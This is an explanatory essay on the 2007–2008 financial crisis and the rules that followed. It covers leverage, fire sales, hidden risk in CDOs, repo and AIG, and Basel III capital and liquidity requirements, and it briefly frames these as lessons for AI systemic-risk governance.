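# Post-2008 Financial Regulation and Hidden Systemic Risk: How the Rules Work and What They Offer AI Governance

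## What systemic risk is and how regulators approach it

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads until the whole system stops working. The term comes from the study of banking crises, in which one bank's failure can bring down others and cut ordinary businesses off from credit. The standard modern case is the crisis of 2007 and 2008, and governments wrote the main rules against systemic risk afterwards, drawing on its lessons. This raises the question, in banking and well beyond it, of whether regulating afterwards is good enough when nobody can see a danger until it strikes.

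Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, doubt that financial authorities can do much better. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, so there are few cases to learn from, and each differs in its details. Authorities generally find out which data mattered only once a crisis has begun, and a supervisor who followed up every possible sign beforehand would mostly chase false alarms. Danielsson and Uthemann also call surprise almost axiomatic, since an authority that saw a crisis coming would have prevented it. That seems too quick, because an authority can see a danger and still fail to act on it. Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, think this is common. Supervisors have plenty of discretion, but they find it hard to use during a boom that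 lenders, borrowers and politicians are all enjoying.

People concerned with AI look to this history because they face the same question with far less experience, and because the EU's AI Act already attaches duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that decades of work on finance trace systemic risk to interactions between the parts of a system, whereas the Act ties it to the capabilities of single models.

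### Balance sheets, leverage and runs

A balance sheet lists what a firm owns (its assets) and how the firm paid for it. Part of the money is debt, which the firm must repay whatever happens. The rest is equity, the owners' own stake, which regulators also call capital. A firm with assets of 100, debt of 96 and equity of 4 has leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, of 25. If the assets lose value, the debt stays at 96 and the equity takes the whole loss, so a fall of 4% wipes it out. Leverage attracts firms because it magnifies gains too. A 1% rise in the assets increases equity from 4 to 5, a return of 25% before interest.

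These numbers are realistic. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) puts the leverage of the investment bank Lehman Brothers at about 25 in November 2005, which means its equity was around 4% of its assets.

A firm can survive high leverage as long as its assets pay out by the time its debts fall due. Banks deliberately give up that protection by borrowing short and lending long, which economists call maturity transformation. A depositor can ask for her money back tomorrow, while the mortgage it funded runs for decades. The arrangement suits both depositors and borrowers, and on an ordinary day few depositors withdraw. But no bank that works this way can repay everyone at once. If enough depositors doubt the bank, it has to sell long-term assets quickly and at a loss, and the last to withdraw may get nothing. So a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw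 first, even if she thinks the bank was sound beforehand. This rush to withdraw is called a run. Government deposit insurance mostly removes the motive for households, but large professional lenders don't have this insurance.

Many of those lenders use repo, short for repurchase agreement. A firm sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon at a set price, so in effect it takes a short-term loan against the security. The lender pays slightly less than the market price, and the difference is called the "haircut". Brunnermeier and colleagues calculate how haircuts limit leverage. At a haircut of 2%, a firm can borrow 98 against securities worth 100 and needs only 2 of its own money, so its leverage can reach 50. If nervous lenders raise the haircut to 4%, the maximum drops to 25, and a firm at the old limit must double its equity or sell half its assets. A rise from 20% to 21% would barely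 change the maximum. Repo borrowers are therefore most exposed to rising haircuts after a period when haircuts have been very low.

Lenders can also refuse to renew the loan, which amounts to a run. Bear Stearns, another American investment bank, collapsed in March 2008 because its lenders stopped lending. According to an account that Morris and Shin (2008) quote, the firm's capital exceeded the supervisory standard up to and including the weekend of its sale.

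### A fire sale, step by step

Suppose the earlier firm, with assets of 100 and equity of 4, aims to keep its leverage at 25, and the price of its securities falls by 1%.

| | Before | After the 1% fall | After selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 99 | 75 |
| Debt | 96 | 96 | 72 |
| Equity | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Leverage | 25 | 33 | 25 |

With equity of 3, the firm can hold only 75 of assets at its target leverage, so it sells 24 and repays debt with the proceeds. In general, a firm with target leverage *L* that loses *x* must sell (*L* − 1) × *x* to return to that target. At leverage of 10, the case Adrian and Shin work through, a loss of 1 forces sales of 9.

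In a nervous market, buyers will want a discount on the 24 the firm has to sell. A sale like this, by a firm that cannot wait for a better price, is called a fire sale. The discount then causes losses for every other firm that holds the same securities, because these firms value their assets at current market prices. Suppose the price drops by another 1%. The first firm now has assets of 74.25 and equity of 2.25, and it must sell 18 more. Price falls totalling slightly less than 2% have led it to shrink from 100 to 56.25. Any other firm with the same holdings and leverage has had to do the same, though it may never have lent the first firm anything.

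A leveraged investor whose assets fall in price can sell, live with higher leverage for a while, or raise new capital, as Hall says in *With leverage comes responsibility*, a speech for the Bank of England. Living with higher leverage risks a more abrupt sale later if prices keep falling. Raising capital would spare everyone else the effects of a sale, but firms in trouble tend to avoid it. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011) explain in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* that once a bank's debt is in doubt, much of the value of any new equity goes to its existing creditors, so shareholders would rather shrink the bank than put in more money.

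Adrian and Shin compared changes in assets with changes in leverage in US data from 1963 to 2006. Households were passive, so their leverage fell when their houses rose in value. Commercial banks appeared to hold leverage fixed, like the firm in the table. Securities dealers, a group that included the big Wall Street investment banks, raised leverage as their assets grew and cut it as their assets shrank, so in a downturn they would have sold more than the table implies. Kerry, Lewrick and Schmieder (2026), in *Understanding hedge fund leverage targeting and fire sales*, find the same two patterns, fixed and procyclical, in most of the quarterly figures for US hedge funds.

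The damage these sales do is harder to measure. Kerry et al. note that a fire sale takes days while the data are quarterly, and that forced selling may be only one of several causes of a market's fall. Episodes large enough to show up in aggregate figures are also fairly rare. The clearest recent case occurred in Britain in September 2022, when leveraged funds using a strategy common among pension schemes took losses and sold assets. ECB (2025) describes the loop that followed, in which falling prices forced further sales, which pushed prices down further.

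### Safe firms, fragile system

Microprudential regulation is the rules and supervision aimed at the soundness of individual firms, while macroprudential regulation is the rules and monitoring aimed at the system as a whole, including risks that firms share or pass to one another.

A microprudential supervisor who looks at the last column of the table would be satisfied, because the firm took a loss, acted promptly and brought its leverage back to 25. Hanson and colleagues give the example of a bank that must hold capital of 6 for every 100 of assets, a figure chosen so that losses have only a 0.5% chance of using up the capital within a quarter. If the bank loses 2, it can bring its chance of failure back to 0.5% by either raising 2 of new capital or shrinking its assets to 66.67, and the supervisor has no reason to prefer one over the other. Shrinking is harmless if this bank alone is in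 trouble, since healthier rivals can buy its assets and take over its lending. But when most banks are shrinking at once, few rivals are left to do either, so asset prices collapse and firms outside finance lose their credit.

Brunnermeier and colleagues call the belief that safe banks add up to a safe system a fallacy of composition. One of their examples is European life insurers, which held a lot of shares when stock markets fell in the summer of 2002. A British solvency test required each insurer to show that it could survive a further 25% drop. To pass such tests, insurers sold shares, which depressed prices and made the tests harder to pass, until regulators in the affected countries suspended the tests for several weeks. The insurers had not borrowed from one another in the way banks do, but rules meant to keep each of them solvent led them to sell at the same time.

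Maturity transformation can be hidden in the same way. Brunnermeier and colleagues use an example from the economist Martin Hellwig. A bank takes a deposit that can be withdrawn at any time and lends the money to a second bank for one week. The second bank lends it to a third for two weeks, and so on, until the last bank lends it to a business for, say, fifty weeks. Each bank lends for only about a week longer than it borrows, but together the banks are funding a fifty-week loan with a deposit that can be withdrawn at any time.

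Similarly, a bank that diversifies across many kinds of asset is safer than one that bets on a single kind, but if all banks diversify in the same way, they will all take losses and sell assets at the same time.

*Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) set out this distinction four years before the crisis began. Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, traced the difference to two models of risk. In the microprudential model, risk comes from outside the firms, and each must be strong enough to withstand it. In the macroprudential model, firms partly create the risk through their own reactions. The soundness of every firm is therefore neither necessary for a stable system, because some failures do little harm, nor sufficient, because stability also depends on how firms stay sound.

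After 2008 this became the stated official view, but how far practice followed is disputed. The BIS's *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* credits the new measures with making the system more resilient and slowing credit growth, but concedes that they have not always stopped imbalances from building up. Kress and Zhang's *The Macroprudential Myth* (2024) argues that the approach changed less than most people believe.

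### From crisis to rules, 2007 to 2010

- **August and September 2007.** Losses on risky US home loans disrupt lending between banks, and the British bank Northern Rock suffers a run.
- **March 2008.** Bear Stearns loses its lenders, and JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy it.
- **September 2008.** Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, the US government rescues the insurer AIG, and the last two of the five big stand-alone investment banks on Wall Street convert to bank holding companies.
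- **April to November 2009.** Leaders of the G20 countries ask how to tell which firms and markets matter to the whole system, and staff of three international bodies answer with the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009).
- **July 2010.** The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law, creates a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system.
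- **December 2010.** The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards, publishes Basel III, its new standards for bank capital and liquidity.

### Reactive, precautionary and evidence-triggered rules

Dodd-Frank and Basel III are examples of reactive regulation: rules written after a harmful event, on the evidence it supplied. Most financial rules have this origin. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a body of regulation that grows piece by piece, often to close a loophole that some fraud or disaster has exposed. They see sense in this, since the rules accumulate practical experience much as the common law does. They also think that the process can drift in a wrong direction for years, and that only a major crisis gives anyone the chance to go back to first principles. (Whether reactive rules are good enough is a long-running argument.)

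Precaution means acting before there is proof of harm. For example, a regulator might forbid banks from holding a new kind of security until its sellers had shown how it would behave in a downturn. The drawback is that some of what is forbidden would have been harmless or useful, and nobody finds out which. Even Brunnermeier and his co-authors, who want stronger macroprudential rules, generally prefer fairly light regulation because they think restrictive control stifles innovation and pushes business towards firms outside the regulator's reach.

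Evidence-triggered rules are duties agreed in advance that take effect when a specified sign appears. Finance already has some, such as a 1991 US law that requires supervisors to take corrective steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels, with more severe steps as capital falls further. Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed another for booms, in which a bank's required capital would rise automatically the more credit growth exceeded an agreed target. The appeal of such rules is mostly political, because legislators make the hard decision in calm times and supervisors don't have to find the courage to restrain a boom.

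All of this depends on picking the right sign. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, the observation by the economist Charles Goodhart that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control, because the people being controlled change their behaviour. A sign can also measure the wrong thing. Bear Stearns had more capital than the standard required on the day it was sold, so a trigger set at that standard would not have gone off.

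## How risk built up unseen before 2008

The losses that ruined Bear Stearns began with subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit histories, undocumented incomes or no money for a down payment. Lenders made about $2.5 trillion of these loans from 2001 to 2006, almost half of it in 2005 and 2006 (Gorton and Metrick, 2012, *Securitized banking and the run on repo*). The typical loan had a fixed interest rate for two or three years and a much higher one after that, so the borrower more or less had to refinance, which worked while house prices were rising.

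Outsiders couldn't easily find out who would take the losses if house prices fell. In 2005 and 2006 about 80% of subprime lending went through securitisation, in which a bank sells thousands of mortgages to a special purpose vehicle. This is a shell company that raises the money to buy them by issuing bonds called asset-backed securities. Quite often the bank still carried the risk on the loans, but its accounts recorded them as sold, so a reader would conclude that the risk had gone too.

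### Vehicles funded by commercial paper

Commercial paper is a short-term IOU that investors usually expect to renew every few weeks or months. Before the crisis, large banks set up vehicles that sold commercial paper, much of it to money market funds, and used the proceeds to buy mortgage securities and other long-term loans. This was also maturity transformation, but it took place off the bank's balance sheet. To reassure investors, the bank typically promised to support the vehicle if the vehicle couldn't renew its paper.

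*Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) puts the amount of this commercial paper at $1,173 billion in mid-2007, equal to 23% of all US asset-backed securities without the backing of a government-linked agency. The banks' balance sheets included neither the commercial paper nor the assets behind it, and the rules required banks to hold little or no capital against promises of support that lasted less than a year. When investors stopped renewing, the assets came back to the banks that had sponsored the vehicles. Those banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve, so they didn't run out of cash, but they now owned assets of doubtful value and had too little capital to absorb the losses.

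A supervisor could have seen most of this. The Federal Reserve had figures for total commercial paper, and anyone supervising a sponsoring bank could ask for a list of its promises. Krishnamurthy and his co-authors think the pattern supports an argument by Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez that avoiding capital requirements was an important reason the vehicles grew. If that's right, the rules helped move risk to where it was harder to see.

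### CDOs and the hundred loans

Securitisation can make a safe bond out of risky ones. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds that each pay $1 but have a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. An issuer pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche pays nothing if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche pays unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time and the senior tranche only 1%. If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than either bond alone.

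A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does this on a larger scale, often with a pool made from the riskier tranches of earlier securitisations. In a pool of 100 equal-sized loans, each with a 5% chance of default, a senior tranche might lose money only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of exactly *k* defaults is C(100, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* loans out of 100. The tranche's chance of loss is the sum of these probabilities from *k* = 21 to 100, which is about 0.00000002, or one in 48 million.

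Now suppose the loans share a cause of default. There is a 1 in 20 chance of a housing slump, in which each loan defaults with probability 24%. Without a slump, the probability is 4%. Each loan's overall probability of default is still 5%, because 0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 4% = 5%.

| | Independent defaults | Defaults that share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability without a slump | 5% | 4% |
| Default probability in a slump | 5% | 24% |
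| Average default probability | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that more than 20 loans default | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 25 |

The senior tranche is now about two million times more likely to lose money, although no single loan has become riskier. If the slump comes, the tranche has about a 79% chance of a loss, and the same slump will hit similar pools across the country. Past defaults give very little warning of this, because nineteen times out of twenty the second pool would have about four defaults, slightly fewer than the five expected from the first.

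The rating agencies didn't assume that defaults were completely independent, so this example exaggerates their mistake. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, also with a 5% default probability, but with a correlation of 0.20 between defaults. The senior tranche, 88% of the pool by value, still earned the top rating, AAA. They then combined the middle tranches of 40 such pools into a second CDO and found that most of it could also be rated AAA if the pools were independent of one another.

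Repackaging like this magnifies small errors in the estimated default rate. In *Find the Mistake*, Waldmann repeats an example with 100 independent mortgages, again with a default probability of 5%, in which the tenth tranche fails if ten or more mortgages default. The chance of that is 2.82%. The example can be extended. If a bank pools 100 of these tenth tranches and slices the pool in the same way, the new tenth tranche should fail about 0.05% of the time, but if the true default rate on the mortgages is 6%, it will fail about 25% of the time. Nobody could estimate subprime defaults to within one percentage point, since the loans were new and house prices had been rising for most of their short history.

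Structured products often appeared in investors' accounts simply as AAA bonds. By mid-2007, 37,000 structured issues were rated AAA in the US alone. Worldwide, about 60% of structured products had that rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Outsiders found it hard to check which assets backed a particular tranche, and most of these securities had no public market price. The rating agencies and the banks that built the CDOs could check more easily, but they also earned fees from these products. Moody's made 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products. In 2007 it downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those it had first rated AAA.

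Even a correct rating estimates only how often or how much a bond will lose, not when. An earlier paper by the same three economists, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), compares many structured products to catastrophe bonds, because they default only in a severe downturn. Investors should want extra interest for losses that arrive when everything else they own is also doing badly, but these products paid far less than alternatives with similar risks.

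### Repo borrowing by dealers

Wall Street's securities dealers financed much of their business with repo, the short-term secured loans described earlier. At the end of 2006, the five big investment banks had pledged about 48% of the securities they owned, by Gorton and Metrick's count. A careful reader could find this in the company filings, but the balance sheets understated how much collateral was in use because accounting rules let a dealer offset a repo loan it had taken against one it had made, if both were with the same partner and ended on the same day. For example, Goldman Sachs's brokerage subsidiary reported $489 billion of pledged collateral in November 2006 but only $306 billion of the matching items on its balance sheet, according to Krishnamurthy and his co-authors.

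The official statistics counted some repo twice and left some out. Suppose a money market fund lends $1 to one dealer, which lends it to a second dealer, which lends it to a hedge fund. Only $1 has come from outside the dealers, but the Federal Reserve's survey of large dealers would record $2 of repo. The survey also left out everyone who wasn't a large dealer. Estimates of the whole US repo market came to about $10 trillion, as much as the total assets of US banks, but Gorton and Metrick concede that nobody knows its exact size.

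Repo between dealers, or between dealers and hedge funds, was the least visible part. As far as Krishnamurthy and colleagues know, neither the public nor regulators had data on how much of it there was. Each firm knew its own loans, so a supervisor with the power to demand that data from every firm could have combined it, but none had.

### AIG's credit default swaps

A credit default swap is a contract in which one side pays a regular fee and the other covers its losses if a given bond or company defaults. AIG, a very large insurer, sold these contracts to banks through its unit AIG Financial Products. At the end of 2007, the unit was covering about $527 billion of debt, including about $78 billion in the safest slices of CDOs. Because it expected never to pay out, it put up no collateral at the start and kept no reserve against the contracts.

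AIG disclosed the total amount it had insured and described the likelihood of payment as remote, which was reasonable on the CDO builders' assumptions. But many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash if the insured securities fell in price or if its own credit rating fell. AIG could therefore run out of money before any of the CDOs had defaulted. It nearly ran out in September 2008, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

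Each bank that bought cover could see its own contract but not how many others depended on the same seller. State regulators watched AIG's insurance companies, which did not include the unit that sold the swaps. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small federal agency for savings banks, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank. It had the authority to examine the swaps but little experience with anything like them.

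### Why calm made the danger worse

Banks measured the risk of their trading with a figure called value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at the 99% level means that the bank expects to lose more than that on only one day in a hundred. Banks usually estimated it from price movements over the last few years or less. (It doesn't try to estimate how much the bank would lose on the hundredth day, which is rather a large omission.)

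For a simple portfolio with normally distributed returns, value-at-risk is 2.33 × daily volatility × the size of the position. If volatility is 1% a day, a trading desk with a limit of $10 million can hold about $430 million of securities. After a few quiet years, measured volatility may be 0.5%, and the desk can hold $860 million without anyone breaking a rule or deciding to take more risk. When volatility returns to 1%, the desk is at twice its limit and has to sell half its securities, probably while other desks with the same model are selling too.

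Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov call the general version of this the volatility paradox in their 2014 paper *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*. In their model, volatility comes both from outside shocks and from leveraged investors selling after losses. When the outside shocks become smaller, investors borrow more and hold less equity. The volatility from their selling doesn't fall along with the shocks, and its peak can even rise. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how much of the borrowing before 2007 was due to calm markets rather than other causes such as cheap credit, but it implies that supervisors should not take low volatility as evidence of safety.

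Market data from early 2007 closely fit this pattern. Gorton and Metrick found that banks lent to one another for three months at only about 0.08 percentage points above the expected overnight rate, which means they worried little that the others would fail. In trades between dealers, haircuts were zero on every kind of collateral Gorton and Metrick tracked. Insurance against a default by Countrywide, perhaps the largest subprime lender, cost an average of 0.51% a year in the first half of 2007 and later rose to more than 11%.

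One price did move early, that of an index of subprime mortgage securities that dealers launched in January 2006. It was the first public price for this kind of risk. The extra interest implied by the index's riskier BBB section rose from 1.53 percentage points at the start of 2007 to 5.52 by 1 March and 6.69 by the end of June. So traders knew that subprime loans were going bad, but for several months they acted as though this was a problem only for the people who owned them.

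### The run, and the dispute about where it happened

In August 2007 lending between banks seized up, and short-term lenders began to withdraw from anything connected with securitisation. Gorton and Metrick describe the whole crisis as a run on repo. Their average haircut across nine kinds of collateral in trades between dealers rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. In their example, which assumes a $10 trillion market, an average haircut of 20% would leave borrowers $2 trillion short.

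Gorton and Metrick also offer an explanation for how a subprime problem reached securities based on car loans and credit cards. Week by week, the interest premiums on those securities rose as banks became more afraid to lend to one another, but had no clear relation to the subprime index. This is consistent with lenders worrying that a borrower would fail and leave them with collateral they couldn't sell, though Gorton and Metrick claim only a correlation.

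Krishnamurthy and his co-authors went looking for the money itself. They collected about 16,000 repo loans from the filings of the 20 largest families of money market funds, and added survey data on securities lenders, the other main source of cash from outside. Before the crisis, these investors' repo loans financed only $196 billion of asset-backed securities, about 4% of the total. Between mid-2007 and early 2009, short-term funding of such securities fell by $1.4 trillion:

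| Source of short-term funding | Fall, mid-2007 to early 2009 |
|---|---|
| Asset-backed commercial paper | $662 billion |
| Securities held directly by money market funds and securities lenders | $570 billion |
| Repo from the same investors | $182 billion |

The timing also points to commercial paper, which began to shrink in summer 2007, while repo against these securities kept growing until Bear Stearns got into trouble in early 2008. The haircuts that money market funds demanded on riskier collateral rose only from about 3–4% to 5–7%.

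Part of the disagreement is about which market to look at. Money market funds mostly lend through a clearing bank that holds the collateral, whereas Gorton and Metrick's haircuts come from dealers trading directly with each other. Their index also gives each kind of collateral equal weight, and assigns a 100% haircut to any kind that nobody accepts any more. In 2008 haircuts averaged 0.9% on well-rated corporate bonds and 68% on the worst mortgage securities. Nobody can convert the index into dollars without knowing how much of each kind the dealers had pledged, so the $2 trillion is best read as an illustration. ICMA, a trade body for the bond markets, has also criticised how Gorton and Metrick calibrated their model.

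Researchers also disagree about what to count. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count only money from outside the dealer network, because loans between dealers pass the same dollar along. Gorton and Metrick in effect reply that every link matters in a run, since a dealer whose lenders want their cash today can't instantly get back what it lent to a hedge fund.

In *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018) looked for evidence on the quantity of funding in the direct market by studying three of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes. The Federal Reserve hardly changed its own haircuts, and when private haircuts rose on one kind of collateral, borrowers brought it more of that kind. This is good evidence that private lenders were restricting funding to dealers, though it can't establish how much funding disappeared in total.

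The run on commercial paper was probably larger and earlier than the run on repo, but the repo run hit a few very important firms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues find that Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup had used riskier collateral for almost half of their repo borrowing from money market funds, and that the dealers that relied most on such collateral became the heaviest emergency borrowers. Debate about these runs continued ten years later because the raw data often didn't exist. Gorton and colleagues note that governments had never tracked some of these markets and had stopped tracking others.

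### Warnings and reassurances

Some economists saw the problem in outline. Claudio Borio and William White of the BIS argued in 2003 that low inflation and freer finance could let credit and asset prices grow to dangerous levels while the usual indicators looked healthy. They wanted central banks to respond to such booms before they burst. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole that finance had given managers a reason to take hidden risks that usually pay a little extra but very occasionally lose a great deal. He doubted that banks holding such risks could supply cash to everyone else in a crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the meeting that he found Rajan's premise largely misguided.

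In April 2006 the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* said that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk to a wider range of investors. The reasoning was partly sound, because many investors can share a loss that would bankrupt a single bank. But a bank that had guaranteed its vehicle's commercial paper hadn't passed on the risk, and the banks that bought cover from AIG had all passed theirs to the same company. Spreading risk also doesn't reduce the losses from a common cause such as a slump, which in the hundred-loan example would be the same however many investors owned the tranches.

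In March 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the effects of the subprime problem on the wider economy seemed likely to be contained. This famous mistake was less foolish than it looks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite an estimate that subprime securities totaled $1.4 trillion at the start of the crisis, and only a fraction of that would be lost. A forecaster who added up the likely losses could well conclude that the US economy would cope. But that total didn't account for leverage, short-term funding and forced sales, and Bernanke had no good data on two of the three.

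The warnings made before 2008 look more precise in hindsight than they were. Borio, White and Rajan described how a crisis could happen, but they didn't say when it would come or that AIG would be in the middle of it. A supervisor who fully believed them would still have had to decide which firms to restrain and by how much.

### Was the crisis avoidable?

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses, according to Accounting Today's *Commission Reports on Financial Crisis Causes*, and concluded in January 2011 that the crisis was avoidable. It blamed widespread failures of regulation, poor corporate governance, excessive borrowing by households and Wall Street, and badly prepared policymakers. HousingWire lists some of the red flags that the commission thought regulators and firms had ignored, including the dramatic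 growth of household mortgage debt and of unregulated derivatives. Courthouse News quotes the report's view that regulators held back because they often "lacked the political will".

The commission's six Democrats supported these conclusions and its four Republicans dissented, which Fox News took as a sign that the report would never be the definitive account. The dissenters also disagreed with each other. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas named ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, a housing bubble and large bets by banks on housing. They thought the majority had listed almost everything that went wrong without working out which parts had caused the crisis. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed the government's housing policy. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he complained that the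 commission had narrated the crisis without coherently explaining its cause.

The majority's list is long, and it is easy to call a crisis avoidable afterwards. A worldwide credit bubble would also have been much harder for American regulators to stop than bad mortgages. But the commissioners disagreed less about bad mortgages than their vote suggests. PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground* points out that the majority and the three-member dissent both criticised mortgage lenders and the securitisation process. The majority report found that in 2005, 68% of one risky type of adjustable-rate loan at Countrywide and Washington Mutual required little or no documentation. This risk was visible in the lenders' own files without a model of default correlation, because a lender who doesn't check incomes will make some bad loans.

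### Three kinds of hidden risk

Some of the risk was hidden because nobody had measured it. Examples include direct repo between dealers and hedge funds, and the number of banks that relied on AIG for credit protection, since each buyer could see only its own contract. Supervisors can address this by collecting the data, but the main difficulty is knowing beforehand which data to ask for.

Other risks had been measured but misread. The CDOs had reassuring ratings, and the trading desks' daily value-at-risk figures and AIG's estimate of its likely losses looked reassuring too. More reporting of these numbers would only have spread the mistake. Someone with no stake in the answer might have helped by asking how the results would change if house prices fell everywhere at once. The commercial-paper vehicles also belong mostly in this group, because supervisors could find the banks' promises but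 the capital rules treated those promises as carrying almost no risk.

People saw the risk in collapsing lending standards but did not act on it because the boom was popular. Better data would have helped supervisors oversee repo, but would hardly have helped them oversee mortgage lenders whose loan files they could already inspect.

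## Capital, liquidity and the handling of failing banks

Basel III requires banks to hold more capital, so that they can absorb larger losses, and more assets they can quickly turn into cash, so that they can survive a run. It also narrows what counts as capital. The old rules let banks include instruments that proved unable to absorb losses while the banks were still operating, as the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) acknowledges.

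### The capital requirements

Most of the requirements are percentages of risk-weighted assets. A bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its estimated risk, so a $100 loan with a 50% weight counts as $50. Common equity tier 1 capital (CET1), mainly shareholders' equity, must be at least 4.5% of the weighted total, and total tier 1 capital must be at least 6%. The difference can be "additional tier 1" (AT1) capital, much of it bonds that turn into shares or lose their value when the bank gets into trouble.

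Banks must hold several buffers of CET1 on top of this. The conservation buffer is 2.5% for all banks except large ones in the US, whose individual buffers are set by stress tests. National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer, normally up to 2.5%, when credit is growing fast, and release it when losses come. They use a formula based on the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide. The largest international banks (global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs) also face a surcharge of 1% to 3.5%, because their failure would do more damage to everyone else. A bank whose capital falls into the buffers can stay open, but the rules restrict its dividends and other payouts until it rebuilds the buffers.

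The leverage ratio doesn't use risk weights. A bank's tier 1 capital must equal at least 3% of its total exposures, including commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. G-SIBs must add half their capital surcharge to that 3%. The name is confusing because a higher leverage ratio means less leverage. At a ratio of 3%, a bank can have exposures of about 33 times its tier 1 capital.

Consider a G-SIB with assets of $1 trillion, risk-weighted assets of $500 billion and a surcharge of 2%. Assume that the countercyclical buffer is zero and that the bank's exposures equal its assets.

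| Requirement | Rate | Tier 1 capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 minimum | 4.5% of risk-weighted assets | $22.5 billion |
| Rest of the tier 1 minimum | 1.5% | $7.5 billion |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | $12.5 billion |
| G-SIB surcharge | 2% | $10 billion |
| **Risk-based total** | **10.5%** | **$52.5 billion** |
| Leverage ratio minimum | 3% of exposures | $30 billion |
| G-SIB leverage buffer | 1% | $10 billion |
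| **Leverage total** | **4%** | **$40 billion** |

The risk-based requirement binds because it is $12.5 billion higher. The buffers account for the whole difference, since both minimums are $30 billion (6% of $500 billion and 3% of $1 trillion). If the bank's risk-weighted assets were below about $381 billion, the leverage ratio would bind instead. With tier 1 capital of $52.5 billion, the bank has leverage of about 19. The leverage ratio alone would allow leverage of 25, about the same as Lehman Brothers had before the crisis.

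### How banks can game risk weights

With their supervisor's permission, banks can use their own models to estimate the risk of many assets. In principle this is more accurate than a standard table, because a bank knows its borrowers better than the Basel Committee does. But a bank also needs less capital if its model produces lower risk weights. If the modellers at the $1 trillion bank revise their estimates and risk-weighted assets fall from $500 billion to $350 billion, the risk-based requirement drops from $52.5 billion to $36.75 billion, even though the loans have not changed.

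The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) cites studies that found large variation in risk weights that differences in the banks' assets could not fully explain. This suggests gaming but doesn't prove it, because honest modellers with little data would also disagree. The Committee notes both that banks have an incentive to minimise the weights and that nobody can reliably model assets that rarely default.

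The leverage ratio limits what a bank can gain from low weights, because it does not depend on models. The output floor, which the Committee added in 2017, limits the gain more directly. A bank must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the supervisors' standard weights, and its own figure must be at least 72.5% of the result. If the standard weights give $600 billion for the example bank, the floor is $435 billion.

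| | Model gives $500 billion | Model gives $350 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based requirement, no floor | $52.5 billion | $36.75 billion |
| Leverage requirement | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Risk-based requirement with floor | $52.5 billion | $45.7 billion |

Without either safeguard, the new model would save the bank $15.75 billion of capital. The leverage ratio cuts the saving to $12.5 billion and the floor cuts it to $6.8 billion, so the bank still gains from gaming the rules.

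A leverage ratio treats a Treasury bond and a risky property loan alike, so if regulators dropped risk weights and relied on a high leverage ratio, a bank at its limit could swap the bond for the loan without needing more capital. The Basel Committee finds that risk-weighted requirements and the leverage ratio complement each other, because they bind at different stages of the credit cycle and for different kinds of bank. The output floor depends on the standard risk weights being about right. If supervisors set the weight for an asset too low, every bank has the same reason to buy it.

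The 2017 package also stopped banks from using their own models for shares, and from using the most flexible kind of model for loans to other banks and large companies. The floor rises gradually and was due to reach 72.5% in 2027, but Regnology's *Basel III finalization Basel IV* gives a later date of January 2028. Basel standards have no legal force in a country until it writes them into its own rules.

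### The liquidity requirements

The liquidity coverage ratio is a bank's stock of high-quality liquid assets divided by its net cash outflows over 30 days of severe stress, and it must normally be at least 100%. A bank that would pay out $180 billion and take in $30 billion under that stress needs $150 billion of assets that it can sell at once with little or no loss. A bond it has already pledged to a repo lender doesn't count. Before 2008, banks treated some asset-backed securities as liquid, then found they could sell them only at a large discount.

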